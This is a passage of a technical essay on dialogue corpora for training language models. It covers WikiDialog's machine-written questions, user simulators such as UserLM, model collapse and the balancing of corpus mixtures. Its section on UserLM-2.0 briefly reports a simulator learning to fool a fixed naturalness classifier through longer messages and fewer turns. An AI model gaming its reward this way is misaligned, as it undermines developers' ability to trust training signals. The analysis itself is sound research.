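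The effects of earlier training can also persist through later training. The same researchers trained simulated users on about a million examples from real conversations. Models that started from a general language model predicted real users' words better than those that started from an assistant. The researchers suspect that training on generated text had made the assistants write less like users. This indirectly supports Zhu and colleagues' caution, but in both experiments the assistant's habits got into the user's turns. Neither experiment shows the user's habits getting into the assistant's turns, which is what would matter for KPT.

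### Questions written with the answer in view

In a real conversation, someone asks a question u in a context C, and the reply s depends on the question. The order of events is

u ~ p(u | C), then s ~ p(s | C, u)

In WikiDialog the reply comes first, and the model finds the question that fits it best:

û = argmax_u p(u | C, s)

No question in WikiDialog comes from someone who lacks the information it asks for. The imagined reader who asks the questions has no goal, so they have no reason to change their mind or repeat a request that the system misunderstood. The answers often fit the questions badly, but neither speaker remarks on it.

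The questions are varied. Dai and colleagues grouped them by their first two words and found that dialogues tend to start by asking for definitions ("what is", "who is") and then branch into many kinds of follow-up. The version of the corpus whose generator learned from forum conversations also includes reactions, such as "Exciting! I wonder if they got a #1 debut with that song." But almost all the turns are requests for information, as they are in the hand-made OR-QuAC, and both corpora are much narrower than real chat.

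The best measurements of that difference come from research on user simulators, models that play the user so that developers can test an assistant without recruiting people. *Flipping the Dialogue* compares UserLM-8b, a model trained on 343,951 real conversations from WildChat, with GPT-4o, which was instructed to behave like a user, spread its request over several turns, be brief and make occasional typing errors.

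| Measure | GPT-4o as the user | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that differ between first turns | 74.4% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| Words shared with the description of the user's goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ends the conversation when the real user did (F1, out of 100) | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the turn | 3.3% | 80.2% | 90.2% |

When GPT-4o played the user, its turns were more alike than real users' turns, stayed closer to the description it was given and almost never ended the conversation. Better assistants were not reliably better at playing the user. For example, GPT-4o-mini, the smaller model, kept to the user's role more often than GPT-4o did.

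The problems with instructing an assistant to play a user apply less to WikiDialog, because Dai and colleagues trained a general model to write missing turns, as the UserLM researchers did. But their model learned its questions from people hired to ask about Wikipedia, not from people with their own reasons for asking, and its input included the answer to each question it wrote.

Newer models have narrowed the gap without closing it. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, trained a simulator called UserLM-2.0 on real user turns and then improved it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. The reward for a simulated conversation is

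r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats an earlier turn word for word or takes on the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's goals that the simulator conveys. Termination rewards the simulator for stopping once it has conveyed them all. Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier classifies the conversation as real.

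The researchers retrained the classifier every 25 steps because a simulator trained against a fixed classifier learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns. Using a language model to judge naturalness also failed. Only 14.0% or 24.5% of the resulting conversations passed as natural, depending on how the judge scored them, compared with 42.0% with no reward for naturalness.

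Gul and colleagues tested the simulators on 2,000 tasks, with four conversations per task. A conversation counted as natural if at least one of three detectors scored it 0.5 or higher. It was valid if it also met the quality and termination criteria and covered at least 80% of the user's goals.

| Who plays the user | Goals covered | Pass as natural | Valid conversations | Median words per goal |
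|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, instructed | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% | 83 |
| UserLM-8b | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% | 204 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% | 59 |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% | 34 |

GPT-5.6-Sol did best of the six assistants that the researchers instructed to act as users, so the problem has persisted across several generations of models. The 71.8% figure for UserLM-2.0 is generous, since fooling one of the three detectors is enough to count. A detector trained specifically to recognise UserLM-2.0 gave that model's conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real, whereas detectors of this type gave real conversations an average of 96.4%.

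Real users also repeat themselves. About a third of their turns only restated things they had already said, and they came back to 38.8% of their goals after first mentioning them. UserLM-2.0 matched both figures closely. Nobody has measured this for WikiDialog, but its user turns are questions fitted to successive sentences of an article, so they should contain very little repetition.

### Reading the questions without writing them

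Training on WikiDialog's system turns gives a model no practice in asking for missing details or answering with a simple "No," even if its input includes every question. For example, if someone asks a bicycle shop "Can you fix it by Friday?" without saying what is broken, a good reply is "What's wrong with it?" If they ask whether the shop sells tents, a good reply is "No."

The machine-written questions only partly explain why a model wouldn't learn to ask for clarification or decline to answer from WikiDialog. Every response there is a sentence from an encyclopedia, so the responses don't include clarifying questions or admissions of ignorance. If Dai and colleagues had paid people to write vague questions for the same sentences, the model would have learned to answer vague questions with confident facts, which is arguably worse. A model has to learn to clarify and decline from the system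 turns, and KPT learns some of this from its other corpora. In Taskmaster, operators ask users to spell names, and in Schema-Guided Dialogue the system asks for missing details.

Assistants have trouble with realistic users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, GPT-4o acted as the assistant on 65 mathematics and programming tasks, with ten conversations per task. It succeeded 74.6% of the time when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b varied its wording and pace more, left out more optional details, and much more often added requirements of its own, such as a name for a function.

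Part of that fall probably comes from the simulator. UserLM-8b conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, about nine percentage points less than GPT-4o did in the user's role. Gul and colleagues warn that such omissions can make an assistant appear to fail, and in their tests UserLM-8b covered even less of the task information. The experiment is consistent with the idea that tidy user turns leave a model unprepared, but it doesn't test that idea, because it measured how GPT-4o handles difficult users, not what it read in training.

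### Evidence in favour of the machine-written questions

Dai and colleagues' raters judged nearly all the machine-written questions relevant to the conversation, and found that they followed up on earlier turns more often than human-written questions did. The raters didn't judge whether a real person would have asked them. Lee and colleagues did ask their annotators about naturalness, and WikiDialog scored as well as DocTalk. But annotators who read one dialogue at a time may miss patterns that only show up over thousands of dialogues. Gul and colleagues think this is why language models judge naturalness poorly, and a handful of human readers would have the same difficulty.

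WikiDialog was also better pre-training data for search than the dialogues its generator was trained on, so the generated text can't just be a worse copy of its source. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generated questions, because WikiDialog contains millions of Wikipedia passages of the kind a search system has to find, which forum conversations lack.

In search, the questions are the useful half of the dialogue, because without them a retriever would get no practice in interpreting a question from the conversation before it. The retriever doesn't write text, so it doesn't pick up the generator's writing habits. KPT's rule makes sense for a model that writes replies, but applying it to a retriever would discard the questions it needs. A developer therefore has to decide what the model is for before judging the quality of WikiDialog's user turns.

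### Encyclopedia sentences as replies

Zhu and colleagues trusted the system turns in WikiDialog because people had written them, but those people were writing Wikipedia articles, not replies. As replies, the sentences are long and full of names and dates. In the statistics Zhu and colleagues report, a WikiDialog system turn averages 18.7 tokens, against 15.1 for a Reddit turn and between 7.5 and 11.2 for the other corpora. About 61% of its words are not stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), compared with 46% to 54% elsewhere. One system turn in the dialogue about the Munich school begins with "However", which follows from the previous Wikipedia sentence and not from the user's question.

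If Zhu and colleagues did delete the questions, the model would have learned to continue a Wikipedia paragraph one sentence at a time, which is ordinary language modelling with speaker labels added. Only the machine-written questions make the text a dialogue.

KPT's keywords reduce the damage from badly fitting questions. In half of the training examples, the input includes the least predictable words of the response, up to 30% of its words. For a sentence about a school that opened in 1977, the date would probably be among them. The model then trains on building a sentence around facts it has been given, so the fit of the question matters less. In the other half, the input mixes in keywords from other turns, and 20% of the time it omits the response's own keywords. So in one example out of ten, the model has to produce an encyclopedia sentence without being given the facts in it.

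Zhu and colleagues also trained a model on the same data without any keywords, so every example it saw was of that unsupported kind. They then used Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations based on Wikipedia passages, to test how much each model used the facts it received. The scores measure the word overlap between a reply and the passage.

| Model (base size) | Fine-tuned on 50 dialogues | Fine-tuned on 200 dialogues |
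|---|---|---|
| T5, no dialogue pre-training | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| Pre-trained on the dialogues without keywords | 5.1 | 10.0 |
| KPT | 14.0 | 12.6 |

When fine-tuned on 50 dialogues, the model pre-trained without keywords was much worse than plain T5 at using a Wikipedia passage, even though its pre-training data included a million dialogues made from Wikipedia. With 200 dialogues, the two were about equal. Zhu and colleagues think that plain response training teaches a model to rely on the conversation and ignore the supplied facts. Reddit probably contributed to the problem too, since it supplied slightly more samples than WikiDialog. The result suggests that human authorship alone doesn't make a good training target, though it doesn't single out encyclopedia sentences as the cause.

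### Sensitive language that the passages didn't contain

A model that writes millions of questions can also introduce prejudice that the source text lacks. To look for this, Dai and colleagues collected 700 terms related to characteristics such as race, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation from earlier studies of bias. Many uses of these terms are harmless. For example, a dialogue based on a passage about transgender rights in Canada includes a question about what an anti-discrimination act means for transgender people. The researchers therefore searched for terms that appeared with adjectives that can have negative connotations, and focused on cases where the passage didn't mention the term.

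They found such combinations in 0.2% to 0.5% of dialogues. At that rate, a corpus of 11.4 million dialogues would contain about 23,000 to 57,000 dialogues with such combinations, and KPT's random million would contain 2,000 to 5,000.

Counting sentences that contain both a listed term and a negative adjective gives only a rough measure of bias. Such sentences can be harmless, and Dai and colleagues say that only expert reviewers could establish whether the dialogues perpetuate unfair bias. The count also misses prejudice in the choice of question. If the generator tended to ask about marriage in women's biographies and about careers in men's, no single question would look suspicious. KPT's rule stops the model from learning to write machine-written turns, but the model would still receive them as input if they stayed in the context.

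Offensive language is still a much smaller problem here than on Reddit. The measures for the two corpora aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that offensive language isn't the main risk in machine-written questions.

### DocTalk and its reported gain of 40%

DocTalk, like WikiDialog, combines human-written system turns with machine-written user turns. Lee and colleagues chose this design partly to reduce the risk of invented facts and partly to save money, since having a model write only the questions cut generation costs by at least 70%.

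The linked articles for each conversation were chosen at random, with a preference for those with many outgoing links. The order of the paragraphs was also partly random, because the scoring model set only the probability that each would come next. Mistral-7B-Instruct, an assistant model, wrote the questions.

DocTalk orders its paragraphs with a scoring model given extra training on 4,240 conversations, some between people and some with chatbots. When the model had to pick the real next system turn from a list of candidates, this training raised its mean reciprocal rank from 0.199 to 0.413 on chatbot conversations, but only from 0.121 to 0.168 on information-seeking ones. The order of the paragraphs is therefore only loosely based on how people move through a subject. A DocTalk conversation switches between articles 23 times on average, while Lee and colleagues cite a finding that real search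 sessions cover about two topics.

Annotators rated DocTalk above WikiDialog for the relevance of its replies (0.94 against 0.87) and for correct language (0.98 against 0.78). DocTalk also scored clearly higher for the specificity of its questions, but a higher score on this measure can mean a less realistic user. In a sample conversation about a hospital in Toronto, the user asks which rankings place the medical school highest "in the years 2023 and 2020", and the next paragraph begins with the school's position in 2023. Someone who didn't already have the answer would be unlikely to pick those two years. The question is specific because the model that wrote it had already read the paragraph.

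Lee and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on about 30 billion more tokens and report gains of up to 40% in context memory and understanding, the ability to find earlier information in a conversation and work out what a pronoun or an instruction refers to. They measured the gains with CoQA and with a language model acting as judge.

On CoQA, DocTalk's gain over plain Wikipedia was only about 12% in relative terms, so the 40% figure can't come from that comparison. If it comes from the language-model judge, it needs more caution, because such a judge may favour replies in the style of other language models. Lee and colleagues also state in their abstract that the gains came without loss of base performance, but the general knowledge score was slightly lower than with plain Wikipedia.

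The CoQA result is evidence against a blanket rule excluding machine-written user turns. Both mixtures drew on Wikipedia, and the conversational format helped the model even though another model had written all the questions. Continued pre-training normally counts every token in the loss, so the model was probably also trained to predict those questions, which make up about 23% of DocTalk's words. Any harm from them was too small to cancel the benefit on this test. However, CoQA's questions are about a given passage, the kind of conversation DocTalk imitates, and a test with vague or mistaken users would be harder.

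### Training on generated text more than once

A more general worry is that models get worse when they train on the output of other models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new training set, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated the process. The rarer kinds of text disappeared first, and later models produced repetitive nonsense. By the ninth round, a passage about medieval buildings had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round, the models degraded only slightly.

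Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) object, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They compared replacing the training set in every round with adding the new text to everything collected so far. For linear regression, the simplest kind of statistical model, they could work out the expected error exactly when the data is replaced and set a limit on it when the data accumulates. Relative to the error after training on real data alone, the figures after n rounds are

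replacing: n

accumulating: at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After ten rounds, the error is ten times as large if each set replaces the last, but at most about 1.55 times as large if the data accumulates. With accumulation, it never exceeds about 1.64 times, however many rounds follow. After n rounds, the newest set makes up only 1/n of the data, so its random errors have a small and shrinking effect. Experiments with language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

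Adding generated data to the real data, rather than replacing it, limits the damage but doesn't remove it. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues argue that even one generated example in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Their proofs also concern simplified models, and they assume that the generated data differs in quality from the real data. Both results can be true, because an error can stay within a limit without ever falling to zero.

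WikiDialog is far from the worst case. Its generator learned from human-written conversations, so only one round of generation separates its questions from human text. The system turns come from Wikipedia, and KPT mixes the dialogues with Reddit and other corpora. But even a single round of always choosing the most probable question can remove the rare ones, as in the example where a 30% habit became a 100% habit. Accumulating data protects against this only if the other data contains the missing kinds of turn. For example, adding real conversations would bring back the user who misunderstands the answer, but adding more Wikipedia dialogues would not.

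## Combining corpora of very different sizes

Other corpora can supply the kinds of turn that WikiDialog lacks, but only if the model trains on enough of those turns. WikiDialog has more than 800 times as many dialogues as DailyDialog, so a model trained on all the available dialogues would learn almost entirely from WikiDialog.

### What KPT trained on

Zhu and colleagues assembled 2.5 million dialogues from all six families. In the table below, a sample is one context-response pair, and the last column gives the average share of words in a turn that are not stop words.

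| Corpus | Published dialogues | Dialogues in KPT | Samples | Tokens per turn | Non-stop words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 13,118 | 11,000 | 76,000 | 11.2 | 46.4% |
| Schema-Guided Dialogue | 22,825 | 16,000 | 309,000 | 10.4 | 52.1% |
| Taskmaster-1 | 13,215 | 11,000 | 211,000 | 8.8 | 52.8% |
| Taskmaster-2 | 17,289 | 14,000 | 218,000 | 9.5 | 53.7% |
| Taskmaster-3 | 23,789 | 19,000 | 360,000 | 10.6 | 53.7% |
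| MetaLWOZ | 37,884 | 34,000 | 323,000 | 7.5 | 49.6% |
| Reddit | 5.1 million (training set) | 1.4 million | 5.2 million | 15.1 | 51.9% |
| WikiDialog | 11.4 million | 1.0 million | 4.7 million | 18.7 | 61.4% |
| Total | | 2.5 million | 11.4 million | | |

KPT's counts for the six smaller sets are all below the published sizes, almost certainly because Zhu and colleagues used only the training portions. They loaded their data with ConvLab-3, which divides each corpus into training, validation and test sets. According to ConvLab's *Dataset Card for Taskmaster-1*, the toolkit drops 40 dialogues that are empty or have only one speaker and puts 10,535 of the rest in the training set. ConvLab's *Dataset Card for Taskmaster-3* lists 18,997 training dialogues, and its *Dataset Card for Schema-Guided Dialogue* lists 16,142. According to the *Dataset Card for MetaLWOZ*, the toolkit holds back four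 whole domains from that corpus, which leaves 34,261 dialogues. All four figures match KPT's after rounding.

KPT's sample counts also fit, since each should equal the number of turns minus the number of dialogues. For MetaLWOZ, that is 357,092 − 34,261 = 322,831, which rounds to KPT's 323,000. For Schema-Guided Dialogue, Taskmaster-1 and Taskmaster-3, the result is within 2% of KPT's figure.

Reddit's drop from 5.1 million to 1.4 million dialogues is harder to explain, because the URL and length rules probably don't account for all of it. The remaining dialogues average about 4.7 turns. If turns broke the rules independently, about one in four would have had to break them to remove that many dialogues. The researchers may have started from only part of the corpus.

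They cut WikiDialog deliberately, choosing a million dialogues at random to avoid what they call an imbalanced training set.

### How much each corpus counts

Reddit supplies about 46% of KPT's samples and WikiDialog about 41%. The six smaller sets contain only 4% of the dialogues but supply about 13% of the samples, because most of their dialogues are long. A Taskmaster-1 dialogue gives about 20 samples, while a Reddit dialogue gives fewer than four.

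The loss is computed over tokens, and the proportions change again if we count those. Multiplying each corpus's number of samples by its average turn length gives WikiDialog about 49% of the tokens, Reddit 43% and the smaller sets 8%, so nearly half of the text KPT was trained to generate came from an encyclopedia.

Using all of WikiDialog would have made the imbalance much worse. At 4.7 samples per dialogue, its 11.3 million training dialogues would give about 53 million samples, or 89% of a mixture of nearly 60 million. On average, about three of the 512 samples in each KPT training batch came from DailyDialog. With all of WikiDialog included, the average would have been less than one.

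Taking one million dialogues from WikiDialog makes it roughly the same size as Reddit, but the mixture is still far from balanced, since Reddit has 68 times as many samples as DailyDialog. Zhu and colleagues tested different pre-training tasks, model sizes and ways of choosing keywords, but they never varied the proportions of the corpora. One million is therefore a sensible guess, and nobody knows whether half a million or three million would have worked better.

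The proportions matter partly because the corpora differ in conversational style. In Zhu and colleagues' ConvLab-3 experiments, a program learned from Schema-Guided Dialogue how to choose an assistant's next move, then practised on MultiWOZ tasks with a simulated user. At first it made far fewer moves per turn and was much less likely to ask the user for details than programs that had learned from MultiWOZ. It initially did no better than a program with no pre-training, but it did better by the end. A model trained on a mixture of corpora has to learn several such styles at once, and it will get the most practice in the style of the largest corpus.

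### Caps, repetition and separate stages

A researcher can also balance a mixture by capping every corpus at the same size. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2023) collected more than 80 dialogue datasets in *DialogStudio* and trained models on a selection of them, taking at most 11,000 dialogues from each. This cap would change the KPT corpora's shares of the samples as follows.

| Corpus | KPT as trained | With all of WikiDialog | At most 11,000 dialogues each |
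|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 0.7% | 0.1% | 7% |
| Schema-Guided Dialogue | 3% | 0.5% | 20% |
| Taskmaster-1, 2 and 3 | 7% | 1% | 55% |
| MetaLWOZ | 3% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Reddit | 46% | 9% | 4% |
| WikiDialog | 41% | 89% | 5% |
| Total samples | 11.4 million | 60 million | 1.1 million |

The cap on dialogues makes the numbers of dialogues equal but not the numbers of samples. Taskmaster would supply more than half the mixture because it consists of three sets of long dialogues, many of them about buying film tickets. The cap would also discard nine-tenths of the samples that KPT used. A cap on samples or tokens would control the balance better.

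Another approach keeps all the data and repeats the small sets. In *DFM*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2022) combined 73 datasets into DialogZoo, a collection covering 15 tasks, from recognising what a user wants to writing a reply. In their preliminary tests, a model trained on all the data mixed together fitted the largest tasks, such as keeping track of the details a user has asked for. They switched to training on 512 samples from each task in turn. A pass ends when the largest task runs out of new samples, by which time the model has gone through the smaller ones more than once. Every task gets the same number of training steps.

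Their finding is the best evidence that imbalance does harm, but it concerns tasks with very different outputs, such as category names and database queries. All of KPT's corpora train the model to write the next turn, so a dominant corpus may do less harm there.

Repeating a small corpus also encourages the model to memorise it. To train equally on each of KPT's corpora, a rotation would have to go through DailyDialog about 68 times for every pass over Reddit, and many DailyDialog dialogues already have copies. Multiplying the loss on each DailyDialog sample by 68 would have the same average effect without the extra training steps, but a single badly written dialogue would then have 68 times as much influence on one update.

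A researcher can also train on the corpora in stages. *GODEL* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2022) started with models already trained on web text and trained them on DialoGPT's 147 million Reddit dialogues. It reports 6 billion tokens in these, or about 41 per dialogue, which is more plausible than the 12 words per dialogue that DialoGPT's own figures imply. The last stage used only data in which the reply depends on a supplied text, including two million examples from an earlier dialogue competition, two large question-answering collections and about 20,000 examples from Schema-Guided Dialogue.

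Training on Reddit in a separate, earlier stage keeps it from outweighing the smaller corpora, which the model learns from last. The last stage is also imbalanced, however, because Schema-Guided Dialogue supplies less than 1% of its examples.

### How KPT uses the words of a reply as knowledge

Zhu and colleagues wanted a model that could use facts from outside the conversation, such as the result of a database search. Few dialogues come with such facts attached, so KPT uses the least predictable words as stand-ins. GPT-2 Large estimates each word's probability given everything before it, and a program uses these estimates to pick keywords, excluding stop words. The program then joins adjacent keywords into phrases, groups the phrases by sentence and writes them in front of the context in random order.

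In one of the paper's examples, a Reddit user objects that the game *Call of Duty* has always worked in a certain way and asks whether it is trying to become its rival *Battlefield*. The keywords are "CoD" and "hit" from one sentence, and "trying" and "become battlefield" from the other. A model given only the previous comment could hardly predict that the reply will mention *Battlefield*. With the keywords, it can learn to build a suitable sentence around the name.

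The loss is the ordinary response loss with the keywords K added to the input:

L = − Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | C, K, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Examples that contain only the reply's own keywords are labelled "grounded knowledge", which means the model should use every keyword. Examples that also contain keywords from other turns are labelled "all knowledge", and the model has to choose the relevant ones. At the next stage, the researchers replace the keywords with real knowledge and use whichever label fits the task.

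### What the experiment found

Zhu and colleagues compared four models with 220 million parameters each, all starting from T5. One had no dialogue pre-training, one was pre-trained on the KPT mixture to write responses without keywords, and the other two were GODEL and KPT. They fine-tuned each model on 50, 100 or 200 dialogues from each of four tasks, and repeated this with five random selections of dialogues.

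The tasks supply different kinds of knowledge. MultiWOZ supplies a list of what the reply must convey, for example that there are nine guesthouses and that the assistant recommends one called Autumn House. OpenDialKG supplies linked facts, such as a novel and its genre. PersonaChat supplies five sentences about the speaker, and Wizard of Wikipedia supplies a passage.

Knowledge utility measures how much of this material the model uses. For MultiWOZ, it is 100 minus the slot error rate, which is the number of details missing from the reply or wrongly added, as a percentage of the details required. A reply that recommends Autumn House but omits the number of guesthouses misses one of the two required details and scores 50. For OpenDialKG, the score measures whether the reply names the same people and things as the reference reply. For the other two tasks, it measures word overlap between the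 reply and the supplied text, ignoring stop words. Scores for different tasks are therefore not comparable.

| Knowledge utility after 50 / 100 / 200 dialogues | T5 | Plain response training | GODEL | KPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | 65.9 / 82.0 / 88.2 | 64.2 / 75.0 / 81.9 | 69.5 / 82.4 / 88.3 | 84.0 / 91.8 / 93.7 |
| OpenDialKG | 54.6 / 57.2 / 52.9 | 52.6 / 60.8 / 65.1 | 59.9 / 68.4 / 68.4 | 63.6 / 72.9 / 74.0 |
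| PersonaChat | 11.9 / 11.8 / 17.5 | 14.2 / 13.9 / 18.1 | 16.0 / 16.3 / 18.7 | 20.1 / 18.4 / 19.5 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 17.1 / 7.7 / 9.7 | 5.1 / 8.1 / 10.0 | 6.8 / 10.6 / 13.6 | 14.0 / 12.4 / 12.6 |

On MultiWOZ, the model trained on 2.5 million dialogues without keywords did worse than one with no dialogue pre-training. Taken alone, the gap at 200 dialogues (88.2 against 81.9) could be chance, because the standard deviations across the five runs were 5.2 and 8.2. But it also did worse at 50 and 100 dialogues, and a repeat of the experiment with a smaller T5 gave the same result at all three sizes. In that repeat, the gap at 200 dialogues was almost the same and the scores varied much less.

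Zhu and colleagues also say that plain training made the model worse on OpenDialKG. Their figures support this only at 50 dialogues, where T5's score had a standard deviation of 23.9. With 100 or 200 dialogues, the plainly trained model did better than T5.

Plain training clearly helped on PersonaChat, where the replies are small talk and depend more on the conversation than on particular facts. It raised BLEU-4 from 1.5 to 2.8 with 50 dialogues and from 2.5 to 3.7 with 200. KPT scored 2.9 and 3.5, so keywords made little difference to how closely the replies matched the reference.

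### The data and the training objective

Plain response training and KPT used the same dialogues and starting model, and each made one pass over its training examples. The difference of about 12 points between them on MultiWOZ at 200 dialogues therefore comes mainly from the objective, meaning what the model had to predict and from what input. KPT also trained for twice as many steps because it makes two examples from each pair, but this is unlikely to explain the difference, since plain training had made the score worse.

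Having keywords matters more than which ones are chosen. With randomly chosen keywords, the smaller model scored 94.7 on MultiWOZ at 200 dialogues, compared with 94.0 with the least predictable words. Random choice did somewhat worse on PersonaChat and Wizard of Wikipedia. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on examples whose input contains part of the answer.

Crowd workers also noticed the difference when they compared replies from the plainly trained model with those from the version given plain training and then KPT, both fine-tuned on 50 dialogues. On MultiWOZ, they preferred the KPT version's use of knowledge 50.3% of the time and the other model's 22.7% of the time, but they saw almost no difference in how well the replies fitted the conversation (35.3% against 34.7%). The workers often disagreed with one another, though less about knowledge on MultiWOZ than on most other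 comparisons.

The experiment shows that when a dialogue corpus makes a model worse, researchers should check the training objective before blaming the corpus. It doesn't show that data quality is unimportant, because both models learned from the same invented addresses and abandoned conversations, and nobody trained KPT on a cleaner mixture.

ConvBERT learned to fill in hidden words in 70 million pieces of Reddit text. Chen and colleagues trained a copy in the same way on 4.6 million pieces of DialogZoo, and it did worse than the original on a standard set of dialogue-understanding tests, which they attribute to the smaller amount of data. Yet their own model, which started from T5 and trained on DialogZoo's labelled tasks, beat ConvBERT on every one of the tests. The comparison is less clean than KPT's because the two models have different architectures, but again the same collection gave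 poor results with one objective and good results with another.

### Do bigger mixtures do better?

| Mixture | Contents | Size | Method of balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPT | the six families | 2.5 million dialogues | a random million from WikiDialog |
| GODEL | Reddit, then data with supplied knowledge | 147 million Reddit dialogues and at least 2 million further examples | separate stages |
| DialogZoo | 73 datasets, 15 tasks | 10.7 million training samples | rotation every 512 samples |
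| DialogStudio models | 26 dialogue datasets and some question answering | fewer than 300,000 dialogues | at most 11,000 dialogues per dataset |

GODEL trained on about 100 times as many Reddit dialogues as KPT, but KPT did better in almost every result in the table. The exception is Wizard of Wikipedia with 200 dialogues, where GODEL used more of the supplied passage. Zhu and colleagues suspect that GODEL learned from too few types of knowledge.

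GODEL's own tests suggest that most of its advantage over T5 appears when there is little data for fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues measured the average word overlap between the models' replies and the reference replies on four tasks. After fine-tuning on 50 dialogues per task, the 220-million-parameter versions of T5 and GODEL scored 34.8 and 42.8. After fine-tuning on the full datasets, they scored 48.4 and 48.9. With 770 million parameters, GODEL scored only slightly higher than T5 even after 50 dialogues per task, 45.8 against 44.5.

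Models trained mainly on Reddit did badly in the 50-dialogue test. The larger DialoGPT scored 23.3 and BlenderBot 13.0, both far below T5 models of similar or smaller size. The models differ in architecture and starting point, so Reddit may not be the only cause, but training on millions of Reddit replies evidently did not teach DialoGPT and BlenderBot to use supplied facts.

Models trained on DialogStudio's much smaller mixture did well without fine-tuning on the test tasks. On CoQA, the set of questions about a passage, one with 770 million parameters scored 61.5 for word overlap, against 43.3 for a GODEL model of the same size. On MultiWOZ the scores were 34.5 and 19.3. The comparison favours DialogStudio because its training examples included written instructions, while Peng and colleagues designed GODEL for fine-tuning.

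DialogStudio also keeps information that a plain list of turns leaves out. Zhang and colleagues include database results in the model's input and, where possible, add four randomly chosen results to the correct one. The model then has to find the result that the reply mentions, such as a hotel, among the others. This is similar to KPT's mixed keywords but uses real search results. It also partly solves a problem in Schema-Guided Dialogue and Taskmaster, where replies state facts missing from the input.

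### Quality scores for whole collections

Zhang and colleagues also tried to measure the quality of their data. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate the system turns in 33 randomly chosen multi-turn datasets from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance, coherence and completeness. Three researchers rated 50 dialogues from each dataset to align the model's ratings with human judgement. Dialogues that scored above 3 counted as high quality, and most scored well.

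These ratings can't help a researcher decide how much of each corpus to include. Zhang and colleagues plot the spread of scores over the whole sample, so the plots don't show whether Taskmaster is better than Schema-Guided Dialogue. The ratings also cover only system turns, so a good score for WikiDialog wouldn't measure the quality of its machine-written questions. GPT-3.5 may also have favoured datasets written by other models, such as SODA, a set of everyday conversations in DialogStudio.

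### Where the corpora are now

By 2026, use of the six families has mostly shifted from pre-training to testing and fine-tuning. The clearest recent exception is Lee and colleagues' 2025 pre-training experiment with WikiDialog and DocTalk.

Some of the text still reaches new models by other routes, such as Reddit's licensing deals and the Flan Collection, which includes WikiDialog. One version of DialogStudio started from Flan-T5, which was trained on that collection, so it probably learned from a little WikiDialog even though Zhang and colleagues did not select that dataset.

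Licences may discourage wider use of a mixture like KPT's. Besides the conditions on DailyDialog and Schema-Guided Dialogue, MetaLWOZ has a separate Microsoft research licence. Zhang and colleagues therefore pass on each dataset's original licence and warn that some users may not comply.

Conversations with chatbots now serve much of the purpose these corpora once did. Even without its near-duplicates, WildChat has nearly four times as many conversations as KPT's six smaller sets combined, and its users wanted something from the assistant. But its weakness is the opposite of WikiDialog's, because ChatGPT wrote the system turns. An assistant trained on those turns learns to imitate another model. Under KPT's rule of learning only from human-written turns, developers could use WildChat to train a simulated user, as UserLM did, but not an assistant.
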